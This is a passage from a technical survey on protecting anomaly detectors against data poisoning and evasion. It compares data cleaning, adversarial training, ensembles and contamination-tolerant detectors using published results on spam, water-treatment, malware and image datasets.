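Data cleaning removes suspicious records before training. It may help because a planted record that looks just like benign data usually has little effect on the detector, so the harmful ones should stand out. *SAGE* (2026) sorts cleaning methods by what the defender knows. Some rely on the labels of the whole training set, and some compare each record with a small verified set. Others, such as spectral signatures, use only the statistics of the data, so they assume that planted records are unusual or form a distinct group.

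Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. During training, a search repeatedly alters the examples to fool the current detector, and the detector then learns from the altered examples. If $w$ stands for the detector's parameters and $r$ is the largest change allowed, the aim is

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\text{loss}(w;\,x+\delta)\Big].$$

This is a zero-sum game, but for a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Training instead uses a search that finds a strong attack, though not necessarily the strongest, and doesn't cover changes larger than $r$. *PatchGuard* (2025), for example, trains an image anomaly detector with a ten-step search that may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. Its tests use a 1,000-step search with the same limit. The training also uses artificial anomalies, so it relies on real anomalies resembling them.

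An ensemble combines several detectors or filters, assuming that data that fool one will not fool the others. If three filters each miss 30% of planted records independently, only 2.7% get past all three, but if they all miss the same 30%, the second and third add nothing. The industrial poisoning tests of Kravchik and colleagues give some support for independent misses, since poison designed for one network failed against another, though the attacker was not trying to fool both.

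Some neural detectors are trained to tolerate contamination. Patra and Ben Taieb describe two approaches. One uses additional classifiers to filter out suspected anomalies, and the other modifies the training itself, for instance by repeatedly guessing which records are anomalous. Both usually require the contamination fraction in advance. They also assume that anomalies are rare enough for the network to prioritize normal patterns, and an attacker who can plant many similar records may violate that assumption.

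### Poisoning designed around the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested data cleaning against an attacker who expects it. The defender applied one of five filters to the data, then trained a linear classifier either to recognise spam in emails from the company Enron or to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

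| Filter | Records it removes |
|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Subspace | Those that the main directions of variation fail to explain, as in the Abilene detector |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

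The attacker added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter then removed the most anomalous 5% of each class, so it discarded more records in total than the attacker had planted. The classifier's error still rose from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

The same filters had defeated every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but those attacks were not designed to evade filters. Most of the filters judge records one at a time, which works for natural anomalies because they arise independently. An attacker can coordinate planted records so that each looks ordinary next to the others, while keeping them all within the filter's limits. The filter also learns what is normal from data that include the planted records. Without coordination, one of the attacks could not raise the error on the emails above 11% under two of the filters.

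This attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Without the test data, the strongest attack produced an error of 19.0% instead of 23.7%. When the defender trained the classifier in a way the attacker had not expected, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, but the other four filters did not.

### What later work found

Some data are much harder to poison than others. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, applied the best known attacks to several datasets, again with 3% poisoned data but no filter. The error rose by 2.7 percentage points for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten sixes from nines, and by 31.9 points for the Enron spam filter. They also proved that the error after poisoning is at most

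$$L+\varepsilon\,\ell(s),$$

where $L$ is the average loss of the unpoisoned classifier on clean data and ε is the number of planted records per clean one. The width $s$ describes how far apart two permitted records can lie in the direction the classifier uses, and $\ell(s)$ is the loss on a record that is wrong by that margin. For the loss function in these tests, $\ell(s)=1+s$. If $L$ is 0.02 and ε is 3%, a width of 3 limits the error to 14%. With a width of 50 the bound is 155%, which is no limit at all.

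A filter helps by reducing $s$. On the Enron data, using two filters together reduced the poisoned error from 34.8% to 28.8%, which is still nine times the error without poisoning. Koh and colleagues report that earlier work could certify the centroid and slab filters on two easily separated image datasets, but not on the emails or the reviews.

An attacker can succeed without knowing which defence is in use. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict numbers, such as house prices or loan interest rates. Their attacker balanced the damage from each planted record against the risk of detection. When the attacker prioritised stealth, most defences made the predictions worse than no defence.

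The robust defences they tested included SEVER, which applies the filtering idea of Diakonikolas and colleagues to each record's pull on the model and comes with a proof. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that attackers who avoid detection usually violate the assumptions of such proofs. Another defence, TRIM, keeps the records that the model fits best. In an artificial example, it started to fail when about 24% of the data were poisoned, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned records. By then the model had moved so far towards the poisoned records that it probably fitted them as well as it fitted the clean ones.

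The paper's own defence, BayesClean, keeps records that lie within the model's estimated uncertainty, which grows when the data are inconsistent. It needs no value for ε and did better than most alternatives when contamination exceeded 20% to 30%. It is another heuristic, and the tests did not include an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

Research on images has found similar results. *SAGE* cites an evaluation of five cleaning criteria on CIFAR-10 in which none isolated clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Methods that relied on a verified set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes the general problem that a more advanced attacker can suppress a feature that a defence treats as a sign of poisoning and keep the harmful effect.

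### Industrial detectors trained on contaminated data

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) compares 11 detectors on data from the Singapore water-treatment testbed. The researchers contaminated the normal training data in three ways: adding random attack records, adding the attack records closest to the benign average, or adding noise to benign records. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. They then set each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data to maximise the F1 score.

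The table shows seven of the detectors. The last column is calculated from the published F1 scores, miss rates and share of attacks in the data.

| Detector | F1, clean training data | Largest drop in F1 | Approximate false-alarm rate, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 | 1.5% |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.6% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.7% |
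| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.4% |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.1% |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.1% |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.126 | 2.6% |

The detectors that depend on nearby records did well on clean data but lost more than half of their F1 score at 1% contamination. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so five planted records similar to a later attack are enough to make that attack look normal. At 1% contamination, its sample of 50,000 training records contained about 500 attack records. An isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate a record from the rest and averages the result over many small samples. A few similar records affect that average less.

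Randomly chosen attack records did more harm than those closest to the benign average. The data split may have contributed, since neighbouring moments of the same attack could end up in both the training and the test data. This may overstate the harm from accidental contamination, but a poisoner who rehearses the planned attack would create much the same overlap.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), the only classical robust estimator in the comparison, had the lowest F1 score on clean data, and its score fell more under contamination than PCA's did. The MCD assumes that benign data form a single elliptical cloud, which is unlikely for a plant whose pumps and valves switch on and off. The researchers also used the MCD's default settings but tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder.

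None of the attackers adapted to a detector, so PCA's good result doesn't contradict the Abilene experiments, where the attacker designed the chaff to mislead PCA.

*Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other data. Contamination lowered the average area under the ROC curve by 11 percentage points for nearest neighbours, 17 for the local outlier factor, and far less for isolation forests. The paper's new neural detector matched the best classical detector on clean training data and beat the best competitor by 3.6 points on contaminated data.

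Older contamination-tolerant networks were less consistent. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) tested six neural detectors with up to 12% of attack records in their training data. One of them, DUAD, repeatedly regroups its training data and keeps the groups that vary least. Its F1 score stayed near 92% on one network dataset but fell from 67.5% to 43.7% on another, in which some attacks closely resembled normal traffic.

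### Cleaning without knowing the contamination fraction

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, published a cleaning method in November 2026 that does not need ε. It works in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the contaminated data for only ten rounds.
2. After each round, measure how similar each record is to its reconstruction.
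3. Score each record by how erratically this similarity changes from round to round.
4. Use an isolation forest to find unusual scores, and remove those records.

The cleaning method assumes that reconstructions of normal records improve steadily, while those of anomalies fluctuate. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, cleaning raised the F1 score by 11.2% on average. On one dataset of simulated network traffic, the local outlier factor's score rose from 0.33 to 0.80, but an autoencoder's average score didn't change on five of the ten datasets.

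The method kept at least 90% of the normal records, but it removed some even when the data contained no anomalies. If the defender then sets the threshold on the cleaned data, false alarms can far exceed the budget, as they do after trimming a calibration set. Masakuna and colleagues avoided this by setting thresholds on separate labelled data. The method also performed poorly once contamination exceeded about 23%.

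The contamination was made up of anomalies from the datasets themselves, so the attacker didn't adapt here either. Nobody tried to design planted records to behave like normal ones during the ten rounds.

### An ensemble that guards a malware detector

Security companies retrain malware detectors on a constant stream of new files. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, May 2026) studies an attacker who adds harmless-looking material to working malware so that the company's system labels the malware benign and learns from it. As a defence, three models examine every incoming file, one using the distribution of its bytes, one its text and libraries, and one its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three models agree.

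The ensemble filtered out 95.6% of the most heavily changed poisoned files. The structural model alone caught 94.2%, so the other two added little. The ensemble also rejected 15.5% of the clean data. At that rate, a company that received all of the roughly 560,000 new malware samples found each day would have to inspect or discard about 87,000 of them.

When no filter was in place and the system gave every poisoned file a false label, the lightest changes did the most damage. They raised the share of malware that the detector missed from 5.3% to 14.0%, although the poisoned files made up less than 3% of the training data. The heaviest changes raised it only to 6.9%. The 95.6% figure therefore describes the attack that did the least damage for the amount of change it made. The attacker had tuned the files against a substitute model trained on public data, not against the ensemble, so the test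 doesn't show what a fully informed attacker could get past it.

The lightest attack also lowered the false-alarm rate, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and left the area under the ROC curve almost unchanged at 0.992. The detector still ranked files nearly as well as before, but its retrained threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. This suggests that much of the damage came from the higher threshold, and that recalibrating on clean files could have undone it.

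### Adversarial training under stronger attacks

Unhardened image anomaly detectors fail badly when an attacker can slightly alter every pixel. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports the area under the ROC curve for ten earlier detectors under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. PatchCore, a widely used detector, scored 2.5% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would score 50%, so under attack PatchCore usually ranked anomalies as more normal than normal images. Three detectors trained to resist attacks scored 29.6%, 26.9% and 2.0%, still worse than guessing. On handwritten digits, the best of the three reached 77.3%.

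A newer detector, from *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), did better. On MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products and their defects, it scored 97.7% on unaltered images and 76.2% under a common 20-step attack. Its score fell to 67.1% against an adaptive attacker that accounted for every component of the defence, so the 20-step test had overstated the detector's robustness by nine points.

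### What a fair comparison needs

Detectors should first be set to the same false-alarm rate. In the water-treatment comparison, the MCD raised roughly 20 times as many false alarms as PCA. Even the detectors with the fewest false alarms in the table had rates more than 20 times a budget of 0.005%. The area under the ROC curve avoids choosing a threshold, but it can hide how a detector performs at the threshold an operator uses. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that an intense attack lowered the area by 6.72% while doubling the error rate at a fixed operating point.

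A comparison of defences needs **equal contamination**, but studies count contamination differently. In the water-treatment study, "10%" means one planted record for every ten clean ones, or 9.1% of the final training set. On Abilene, the 10% chaff figure measured traffic volume, not the share of records. A comparison also has to give every defence the same information about ε, since a method given the true value has an advantage, and defenders rarely know that value.

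**An attacker who knows the defence** is the most demanding condition to test, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. Reusing one attack favours whichever defence it wasn't designed for, as in the ANTIDOTE experiments. Finally, **results on clean data** show the harm a defence does when there is no attack, including the benign records it discards.

None of the three 2026 studies on contaminated industrial data, data cleaning and malware meets all these conditions. Koh and colleagues used an informed attacker but compared only heuristics. In their DNS comparison, Petrova and colleagues gave every detector the same false-alarm limit and looked for the best attack on each, but they included neither poisoning nor a hardened detector. No study described here runs a robust estimator, an equilibrium detector and a hardened neural network through the same test, so we can only compare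 what each approach is meant to achieve and how it has failed.

| | Robust estimators | Game solutions | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Limits the error of an estimate for any planted data up to ε | Limits the attacker's gain from any attack in the model | Usually none beyond the attacks tested |
| Computation | Fast for a mean, heavy for a covariance matrix with many features | From a simple formula to NP-hard | From minutes of cleaning to repeated attack searches during training |
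| Knowledge required | Usually a limit on ε, and the general shape of benign data | The attacker's options and rewards, and how benign data behave | Often example attacks, verified data or ε |
| When assumptions fail | May discard benign groups or do worse than no defence | May leave the most valuable attack open | Hard to predict without a new attack |

Robust estimators address poisoning, while game solutions mostly address evasion, so a defender can't simply choose the strongest guarantee. Most of the games described earlier also assume that the defender knows how benign data behave, and poisoning can distort that knowledge.

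The choice of method often depends on what the defender knows. An electricity company knows how many meters it owns and can estimate how many an intruder could take over, so it can set a realistic limit on ε. The operator of a public web server usually has no such figure. Similarly, a bank can put a price on a fraudulent payment more easily than a hospital can on a stolen file.

With methods from robust statistics and game theory, a defender can examine in advance what happens if the assumptions fail, for example by recalculating the threshold for twice the expected contamination or the attacker's gain under a different reward. The equivalent check for a heuristic is to hire someone to break it, and a failed attempt is only weak evidence that other attacks would fail too.

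### Where heuristics are the better choice

On complex data, a heuristic is often the only protection available. The robust methods described earlier would need billions of images to estimate the covariance of 10,000 pixel values, and the estimate would still be little help in telling whether a photograph shows a cracked bottle. A neural network can learn to recognize the crack, and adversarial training makes the network harder to fool, though not reliably. *PatchGuard* reports a 68.5% improvement in detection under attack on the MVTec photographs.

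Heuristics also handle unplanned contamination well. Old intrusions and mislabelled records don't adapt to a filter, so the results of Masakuna and colleagues apply more directly to them than to deliberate poisoning. Careless attackers reuse known methods, so a defence that stops those methods is still worth having. Replacing a nearest-neighbour detector with an isolation forest has few drawbacks, although in the water-treatment study the isolation forest started with a lower F1 score.

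A defender can also combine the approaches. For example, a neural network can compute the anomaly score while conformal calibration on vetted records controls false alarms. The game-trained network of Petrova and colleagues is another combination.
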